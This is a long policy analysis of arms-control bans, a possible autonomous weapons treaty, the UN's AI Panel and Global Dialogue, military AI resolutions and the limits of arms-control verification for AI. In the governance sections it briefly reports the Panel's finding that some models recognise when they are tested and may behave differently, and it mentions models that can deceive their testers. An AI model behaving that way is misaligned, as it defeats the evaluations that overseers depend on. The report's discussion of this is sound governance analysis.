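The landmine ban has the best record. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that more than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and in 2024 it listed 12. Some of the 12 may not be producing mines, because the survey keeps a state on the list until it renounces production. Open trade between states has almost stopped, and several governments outside the treaty have banned exports. Members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The survey estimates that states outside the treaty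 held about 160 million in 1999 and that world stocks have since fallen below 50 million, though part of this drop comes from states that later joined.

These figures overstate the treaty's effect if read as causal, because governments that were ready to give up mines were also the most likely to join. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. A better test is what a state outside the treaty does when it has a military use for mines. Since the Gulf War of 1991, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 it pledged not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in Norms Without the Great Powers (2017) that the treaty had influenced American conduct even though the United States rejected it.

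That restraint has weakened. The first Trump administration lifted the limit in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022 but approved shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022.

The treaty banning cluster munitions shows a similar division between members and non-members. Members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, containing 179 million bomblets, and Cluster Munition Monitor has recorded no use by a member. About half of the 34 states known to have produced the weapons have stopped. But Russia, Ukraine and Syria, all outside the treaty, have used them extensively, and the United States sent several shipments to Ukraine from July 2023.

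The treaty did constrain the United States in some ways. By 2010 the United States had removed its stocks from Norway and the United Kingdom, which had both joined. It kept others at a base in Germany, also a member, and some of the shipments to Ukraine came from there. Manufacturers in countries that had not joined also came under pressure, because several members had prohibited investment in companies that made the weapons. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer produced them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced the end of production in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

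It is hard to find any effect of the Arms Trade Treaty on states outside it. The United States and Russia, neither of which is bound by the treaty, accounted for just over half of major arms exports in 2020–24, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Members also interpret their duties differently. France and the United Kingdom continued to arm Saudi Arabia during its air campaign in Yemen, while UN investigators were reporting unlawful strikes.

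The nuclear ban has had the least visible effect. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from 270 warheads in January 2017 to 600 in January 2025. The world total fell over the same period, but mainly because Russia and the United States dismantled warheads they had already retired.

States outside a ban changed their behaviour most when they could do without the weapon and when members could withhold something from them, such as orders, investment or a place to store munitions. More than 90 members of the landmine ban have also destroyed their own stockpiles. No member of the nuclear ban had a warhead of its own, so members could condemn the weapon but not reduce the number of states that had it.

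### The withdrawals since 2025

Some members have since left. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five gave formal notice over the summer. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026.

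The governments gave much the same reason. Russia had invaded Ukraine, was not bound by either treaty, and used both weapons. The ministers argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend the frontier. They also said they would continue to respect humanitarian law. Finland and Lithuania later made plans to produce mines domestically.

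Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The landmine treaty lets a member withdraw on six months' notice, but if the member is at war when that period ends, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. It argued that Russia had gained an advantage by using mines. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

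The five states that left the treaty were among those that gave up the most by accepting the ban. Most of the treaty's more than 160 members give up little, because they face no likely invasion. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay, so a dangerous neighbour does not by itself make a state leave. Still, the withdrawals support the objection that a ban is least secure where a member faces an armed rival that never accepted it.

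### An autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to pursue rules "elsewhere". He quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, as saying that the result cast doubt on whether the current framework was viable. The ICRC called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricting the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These statements set out an aim but no host, forum or date. Nakamitsu wanted states to start work under the new CCW mandate the following Monday, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

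More detailed proposals came before the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued that the choice of forum mattered less than starting, and that willing states should go ahead if others refused. The campaign considered one year of negotiations enough. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven states that proposed a one-year mandate inside the CCW had planned 25 days of talks in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Organisers could use either timetable outside the Convention. The nuclear ban conference needed only about four weeks of meetings.

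It is less clear how many states would come. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that have expressed support for a binding instrument. Just over 70 say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, but even that number may be too high for talks outside the CCW. It grew out of a joint statement that Brazil read for 42 countries in September 2025, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes those countries as ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". Some of them may not be willing to leave it, and South Africa had already warned against moving the talks.

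The behaviour of likely organisers in November is also reason for caution. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Brazilian diplomat who told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Having accepted a two-year mandate, these governments might find it awkward to open a rival process before it ends. In 1996 and 2006, Canada and Norway announced their plans immediately or within months after the CCW failed.

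Governments could also negotiate through the General Assembly instead of an independent process. The Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and it could convene a conference as it did for nuclear weapons. The October majority was well above two-thirds, although a state that votes for negotiations in general may still oppose a particular forum. SIPRI (2025) had already called the end of 2026 a critical juncture because the CCW mandate would expire while work continued in the Assembly and in smaller groups of states. It suggested that governments might be missing a chance to connect the autonomous weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

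The first argument for leaving the CCW is that a treaty negotiated elsewhere could cover more. States could restore provisions that delegations removed in September, such as the coverage of design and development, and could go further than the expert group did. Stop Killer Robots, for example, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it says the group's text does not address. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots jointly accused some governments of "weaponizing" consensus, a tactic that a voting rule would prevent.

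A treaty might also do some good without the largest producers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The landmine ban requires its members to make violations a crime under their own law. Members of a new treaty could likewise criminalize the private building and dealing of prohibited weapons, and could refuse to export components for them. These measures would have limited effect on groups that can assemble weapons from ordinary drone parts, because those groups do not need a foreign arms supplier.

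The main objection to a treaty without the major powers is that it would not bind the states most likely to use autonomous weapons, and this time more states than the United States, Russia and China could stay out. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that two EU diplomats named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel alongside the United States as states that resisted binding rules. The United Kingdom and Japan joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and Turkey joined the landmine ban. France and Germany joined both, but neither called for a fully binding protocol in November. If these countries stayed out, the treaty would lose much of the industry and territory through which earlier bans affected the United States.

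Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than mines. A mine stays in the ground, and an investigator can identify the type and often the country that made it. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target, so a government can deny that it used a prohibited weapon. Armies were also already turning away from landmines when the ban was negotiated, but they are now investing in autonomy. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

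On this evidence, willing states could probably negotiate a treaty outside the CCW within two years. It would give its members clearer rules than the CCW is likely to produce, and it might restrain their exports. It would be unlikely to change how Russia or the United States fights in the near future. The states on Russia's border might not join at all, having just left another ban because it did not restrain Russia. The treaty's value therefore depends largely on the middle powers, which, judging by the cluster munitions talks, would ask for exemptions in return for joining.

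### Whether the route could work for frontier AI

A treaty on frontier AI would start from a weaker position than the landmine ban did. Many countries had landmines when that ban began, and each one that joined reduced the number of armies with mines. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, and those two countries also host most of the known computing power. Institutions elsewhere produced about one in eight of the notable models of 2025, and not all notable models are frontier models. As with the nuclear ban, most members would be promising not to build something they could not build anyway.

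Public disapproval may give an AI treaty more influence than a nuclear weapons treaty, because AI companies sell to the public, recruit staff internationally and need investors, so they may be more sensitive to it than a defence ministry is. Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making cluster munitions although their governments had not joined the ban. However, cluster munitions were a small part of either company's sales. Frontier models are the main product of several AI developers, and a company is much less likely to give up its main product because foreign governments dislike it.

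The members would also have to agree on what to condemn. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions targeted specific weapons and showed the people those weapons had injured. A frontier model is a general-purpose system that millions of people use for ordinary work, including officials of the governments that would condemn it. Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous, with richer and poorer countries in particular holding different views, as Goldberg notes when introducing an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

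Specific practices might be easier to stigmatize than AI as a whole. For instance, a group of states could declare it unacceptable to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, or to release a highly capable model that nobody outside the company has tested. Companies could keep their product under such a rule, so they would lose far less by complying than they would under a ban. But outsiders would need a way to detect violations, which would be harder than with landmines. A landmine victim is evidence that someone laid a mine, whereas a company can train a dangerous model or skip a test without anyone outside noticing.

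The United States and China also have a motive similar to the one behind the recent withdrawals, in which Finland and Poland gave up a limit because a rival had never accepted it. Each has reason to fear that the other will gain an advantage from more capable AI, and a treaty that neither has joined does not reduce that fear. Pressure from other countries could make it politically harder to refuse a limit, but each government would still want assurance that the other was observing the same one.

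## What the UN's bodies for AI may and may not do

The General Assembly's work on frontier AI is much more modest than a treaty. In August 2025 it created the Panel to assess the evidence and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), to discuss that evidence. It limited both to non-military AI because states discuss military AI separately. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, so the United States could object to this work but not prevent it.

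### Resolution 79/325

World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the two bodies, as part of a non-binding text on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted the bodies' terms on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research" | "Discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" |
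| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Product | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs if needed | A summary drafted by two co-chairs |
| Reporting and meetings | Presents its report at the Dialogue; updates the Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |

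Most of the limits come from the verbs in the resolution. The Panel analyses existing research, so it has no mandate to test AI models itself, and the resolution does not oblige companies or governments to give it data. Participants in the Dialogue discuss and share. The resolution gives neither body the power to negotiate a treaty, investigate a state or penalise one. "Non-prescriptive" means that the scientists can describe a risk and what is known about a measure against it but should not tell governments to adopt that measure.

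The Assembly provided no new money. The UN Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The first donors to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. The Panel's secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Publishing donors' names makes undue influence easier to spot, but donors can still stop paying if they lose interest.

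The restriction to civilian AI appears in the resolution's preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the bodies' tasks. It became stricter during the negotiations. In the second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied it to the focus of the resolution itself, and the fourth, of 17 July, extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, which are "limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly kept that wording. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change. A preamble normally explains a resolution and does not create duties, but the Panel treats the restriction as an explicit limit on its work.

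According to the UN General Assembly's record, the resolution on AI passed without a vote. The United States did not call for a vote on it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States did call for one that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text.

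### The vote on the Panel's members

The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. The resolution allowed at most two people of the same nationality or affiliation, excluded UN employees and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The list included two Americans and two Chinese.

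This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed everyone on the list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour. These included America's allies in Europe and Asia, as well as China and Russia.

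Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The United Kingdom raised a more general concern about independence and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

Under a consensus rule, either the United States or Ukraine could have held up the appointments. Majority voting allowed the Panel to start work within weeks, but without the support of the United States, which leads in AI.

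### What the Panel found about governance

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, as the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) records. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

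The Panel's main finding on governance is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They can make decisions about AI now, with weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk finding that it is too late to intervene. The evidence is weak partly because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and partly because some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

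The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to technical standards and company codes of ethics. Most operate at the level of individual companies, and few include a way to measure whether they work. Some measure only inputs, such as how much an organisation has spent or how many people it has trained. A government looking for a policy to copy therefore has little evidence about which ones have succeeded.

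AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, make oversight harder. Existing institutions developed around models that produce an output for a person to check. When an agent's action goes wrong, there may be no identifiable person who made the decision. Many laws and company policies require "human oversight", but the Panel found that nobody has turned this into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene and whether an action can be reversed. Placing a reviewer at the end of the process does not reliably improve the result.

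Citing the UN's trade and development agency, the Panel reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), says the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The co-chairs' report does not always avoid recommendations. It calls a move from moderating content to governing the design of AI systems the "most urgent governance shift required", which is hard to read as description. It also calls a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and developers "one promising option". That may be right, but the report comes from a UN body whose secretariat is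 a UN office.

The AI Panel had full discretion over its report and finished it in about three months. Governments did not approve the text, so any government that dislikes a finding can reply that it never agreed to it. On climate change, governments go through the summary of each major scientific assessment line by line before the UN's climate panel publishes it. That procedure is slow and lets governments dilute the wording, but afterwards they find it harder to dispute the science.

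### The first Dialogue

The Assembly formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, and its first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. All 193 UN members were entitled to attend, though the Brookings briefing describes them all as participants.

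The session ended with a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, because the Assembly had asked for nothing else in Resolution 79/325. Governments did not have to approve the summary, so they avoided the kind of bargaining over single words that took up the last night of the autonomous weapons talks. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the session and commits no government to anything.

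The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, as listed by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can support development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
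- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments would object to any of these four, none of which would limit what a company may build or oblige it to disclose anything. In the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most of the other groups, such as civil society, put safety first. Many of the governments at the session saw having too little AI as the urgent problem. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, likewise asked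 for financing and measurable progress.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) doubt that more discussion is useful. They argue that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms on the agenda, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to set out what it expects of governments and frontier companies, such as mandatory disclosures, and to give regulators practical tools, such as procurement standards. The Dialogue could offer such tools under its mandate, which includes sharing good practice, but it could not make disclosure mandatory.

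The co-chairs of the next session, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task. They must consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The resolution does not specify a procedure for reaching agreement. If governments follow the UN's usual preference for consensus, the United States could block the understandings or dissociate itself from them. The result will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

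The text convenes the Dialogue "annually" but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a Brookings discussion took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, though the text is less definite.

### The separate discussion of military AI

The Assembly's First Committee has its own series of resolutions on AI in the military domain, which cover more than autonomous weapons. An AI system that sorts intelligence reports or plans supply routes doesn't select targets, but it can still affect how a war is fought.

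The United States voted for the first of these resolutions in 2024. On 6 November 2025 the committee approved a second by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions, but this time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/58.

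The resolution asks little of states. It urges them to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and it provided for three days of informal talks in 2026 and a summary of them. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States objected mainly that the text risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology and American forces.

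On the same day, the committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions, and the United States again voted against. The first resolution received 51 more votes in favour. This suggests that many governments are more willing to support a discussion of military AI than a specific demand on the nuclear powers, though the comparison is rough because the two resolutions differ in subject as well as in strength.

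The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a body that any UN member can join, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The three strongest military powers behaved differently:

- The United States stayed away.
- Russia attended and said it would accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, a body in which every member can block a decision. Earlier in the year the United States had opposed an agenda item there on new technologies, which prevented the Commission from meeting formally.
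- China had voted for the resolution and supported a new process. It also accused the absent Americans of weak oversight of their AI companies.

Just Security suggests that a promise of consensus might make Russia and the United States more willing to take part. Consensus would also give each of them a veto, the same power that kept the word "negotiate" out of the autonomous weapons mandate. A working group that decides by majority could produce recommendations sooner, but the armed forces with the most advanced AI might ignore them.

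Timing was also a problem for the resolution's sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, because many states wanted to know what would happen to the CCW's expert group before committing to another forum. The November decision gave that group two more years, so a new working group would have to run alongside it and divide the subject with it. Small delegations already struggle to cover the UN's existing disarmament meetings.

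### What falls between the two tracks

The boundary between the civilian and military tracks is awkward because civilian and military users often share the same model, as the Panel's report shows. The report excludes autonomous weapons and other military uses, but splits the risk that AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It covers misuse by private groups and excludes these risks as far as they concern the military domain. If a model gives the same dangerous answer about a pathogen to a terrorist and to a scientist in a state weapons programme, the Panel can assess only the first case, even though the model and the failed safeguard are the same in both.

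Cybersecurity raises the same difficulty. The report describes how frontier models found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel can discuss what this means for banks, hospitals and power grids, but it cannot consider how a military cyber unit might use the same capability, even though such a unit may be its best-funded user.

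Some questions arise because civilian and military customers buy AI from the same companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A company may therefore have to drop a restriction on its model or lose a large customer. The Panel can study the company's safeguards but not their removal for military use. Governments could raise the matter in the talks on military AI, but the United States did not attend them.

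Leaving the armed forces out of the civilian resolution may also have helped it pass without a vote, given how several states voted on military AI ten weeks later. Much of the Panel's evidence is still relevant to the armed forces. If a model can deceive the people testing it, for example, a defence ministry has as much reason to worry as a hospital. But the Panel cannot assess the effects of such failures in war. The Assembly has not given the military talks their own scientific panel, although the UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva in June.

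In his opening speech at the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. But according to Aneja and Gupta, the use of AI in warfare was largely missing from the discussion that followed.

### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council could deal with both civilian and military AI. Under the UN Charter it can act on any threat to international peace, and it decides for itself what counts as one. It can then impose economic sanctions or authorise the use of force.

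The Council can also make rules that apply to every state. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. It bound states under international law without ratification by their parliaments. The Council could use the same method for AI, for instance by requiring every state to make developers protect the weights of their most capable models from theft or report serious incidents. Such a rule would bind the United States and China even if neither joined a treaty on AI.

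The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither would be bound against its will. All five permanent members voted for resolution 1540, which was aimed at terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. A measure to keep powerful AI from criminals might pass for the same reason. A limit on training or releasing frontier models would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and their governments would have little reason to allow it unless they had already agreed on it between themselves.

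So far the Council has used its meetings on AI for briefings. The United Kingdom convened the first in July 2023, when Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. The United States convened another in December 2024, during its presidency of the Council. Neither meeting led to a resolution on AI, nor did a session on 24 September 2025. Klare reports that Guterres said at that session that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the same session. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Council.

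A briefing can draw attention to a danger, and it lets the ten elected members question people they would not otherwise meet, but it creates no obligation. The Council's rules were the same in December 2024 and September 2025, but the American government and its view of what the UN should do about AI had changed.

### The American objection and the case for universal membership

American officials have given several reasons for opposing a UN role. According to the Associated Press, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the Assembly in February 2026 that the Panel was "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she called the selection of the Panel's members opaque. She promised support for "like-minded nations working together" instead.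 In the debate on military AI, the United States also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

The argument about authority does not apply to the existing bodies, because the Panel cannot recommend a policy, let alone impose one. The argument works better as a warning about the future, since many governments want these discussions to lead to rules. According to the United Nations, the G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" before the vote on the Panel.

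The Panel includes experts from China, Russia and Iran, so the fear of authoritarian influence is reasonable in principle. But its first report warns that governments can use AI to surveil whole populations. It also cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter media control more favourably. A panel that served those governments would probably have left this out. One report does not settle the matter, and later ones may come under more pressure.

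The objection about competence is harder to reconcile with how the United States has voted. In February it urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, the first of which was international peace and security. Three months earlier it had voted against a resolution on the implications of military AI for international peace and security.

The United States is also less absolute in practice than in its speeches. In one statement, it rejected the military AI resolution but joined the consensus on a UN process for cybersecurity, with reservations about cost and wording. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent from the July Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues name a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke there. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The accounts may differ because the United States did not send a more senior delegation.

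The G77 supports the UN because it wants a share in both AI and the decisions about it. China supports the UN too, and at the vote on the Panel it asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China risks little by supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, because neither can restrict Chinese companies, and its support earns goodwill among governments that want access to AI. China has also promoted its own organisation in Shanghai, WAICO, so its support for the UN does not mean it wants the UN to be the only forum.

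The best argument for the UN is that it includes the 118 countries that take no part in other discussions. AI affects their workers, elections and public services, and they have had little say over it. Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue and "full standing to shape outcomes", according to IT-Online. Rules on matters such as incident reporting also work better if many countries apply them, and governments are more likely to apply rules they helped write.

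An equal seat does not give a country equal influence, however. Estonia and El Salvador could write the summary of the Dialogue but not change how an American or Chinese company trains its models. Universal membership also gives seats to governments, some of which do not represent their own people.

A universal forum remains universal even when a powerful member stays away. Just Security points out that the test is whether every state can take part if it chooses. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one a year later, after a change of president. If a later administration changes course again, it can take part without first negotiating admission.

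## Why the methods of arms control fit AI poorly

None of the UN's AI bodies can check whether governments or companies are keeping their promises. Governments that wanted a verifiable limit on frontier AI would probably borrow from arms control, whose stricter regimes define what they cover, count it, inspect it and respond to violations. AI causes difficulties at each step, though some are smaller than critics claim. Several older regimes are also in poor condition for reasons unrelated to AI, so if governments fail to agree on rules for AI chips, for example, the reasons may have little to do with the technology.

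### Defining what to control

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty. Members write the lists into their own law and decide for themselves which exports to license. Many entries depend on a measurement. For example, an exporter can tell from a data sheet whether rechargeable battery cells need a licence. They now need one only if they store more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

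Governments can define AI chips by technical thresholds. The EU requires a licence for any chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000, a score calculated by multiplying the chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Since 20 November 2026, it has also required one for data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their density, the score divided by the area of their processing dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 needs a licence if its die measures 400 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.5, but not if its die measures 600, which gives a density of 5. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

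The EU adopted these entries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members change its control lists by consensus. Russia is a member, and SIPRI reports that it has been vetoing new entries there and in the groups that cover nuclear and missile exports. At their last annual meeting, in December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which mentions no change on chips. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that the other members cannot expel Russia, because no procedure for expulsion exists and any attempt would need Russia's agreement.

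During 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and several other members therefore adopted similar national controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. The European Commission could legally add an item to the EU's common list only if the item reflected an international commitment. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the regimes had agreed, and recorded that in May 2025 all the member states had accepted further commitments of their own. Those commitments gave the Commission a basis for listing the blocked items, and it used the same method for the chips it added in November 2026.

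Russia's veto delayed common controls on chips but did not prevent them. The main problem is uneven coverage. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that before the 2025 update, more than half of the EU's members had their own extra controls, and a company could move goods to a member without such controls and export from there. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls. Wassenaar has still been useful for technical discussion. SIPRI notes that members talked through semiconductor controls there before adopting them at home.

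The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* argued in 2024 that a well-functioning Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have coordinated controls on advanced computing. That is plausible, but adding a technology can take up to three years even without a determined opponent. Wassenaar also covers only what members sell abroad, so it would not have limited AI development in the countries that lead in it. China applied to join in the 2000s and is still not a member. The United States is a member but can train any model without consulting the others. In March 2025, its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

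A trained model is much harder to define than a chip, because no data sheet gives its capabilities. Legislators have used training compute as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers can use relatively few extra operations to improve a model after its main training run, or to transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold may therefore be about equally capable.

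Governments have struggled even with narrower definitions. In the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, they argued over whether the term should cover only lethal systems, and whether a system had to identify a target, as well as select and attack it, to qualify. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to keep "identify", partly out of concern that the talks would otherwise extend to guided missiles. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes such disputes to states' interests in how much a future instrument would cover, which better technical drafting would not change.

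### Counting kilograms and counting operations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. It uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* quotes as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, according to an IAEA table reproduced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The figures allow for losses during manufacture.

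Expressing a stockpile in significant quantities gives a measure of how dangerous it is. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. This matches press reports that the material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

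Critics have long said that the IAEA sets its quantities too high. Estimates reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* suggest that a skilled designer needs less than half as much. Better engineering reduces the amount required, so nuclear material is not a perfectly fixed measure. But physics sets a minimum, and the 8 kg figure is much the same in the IAEA's older table and in its 2022 glossary.

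A limit on compute has no such floor. Suppose that an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^26 operations, and that a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, achieves in practice. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wants to reach the limit needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

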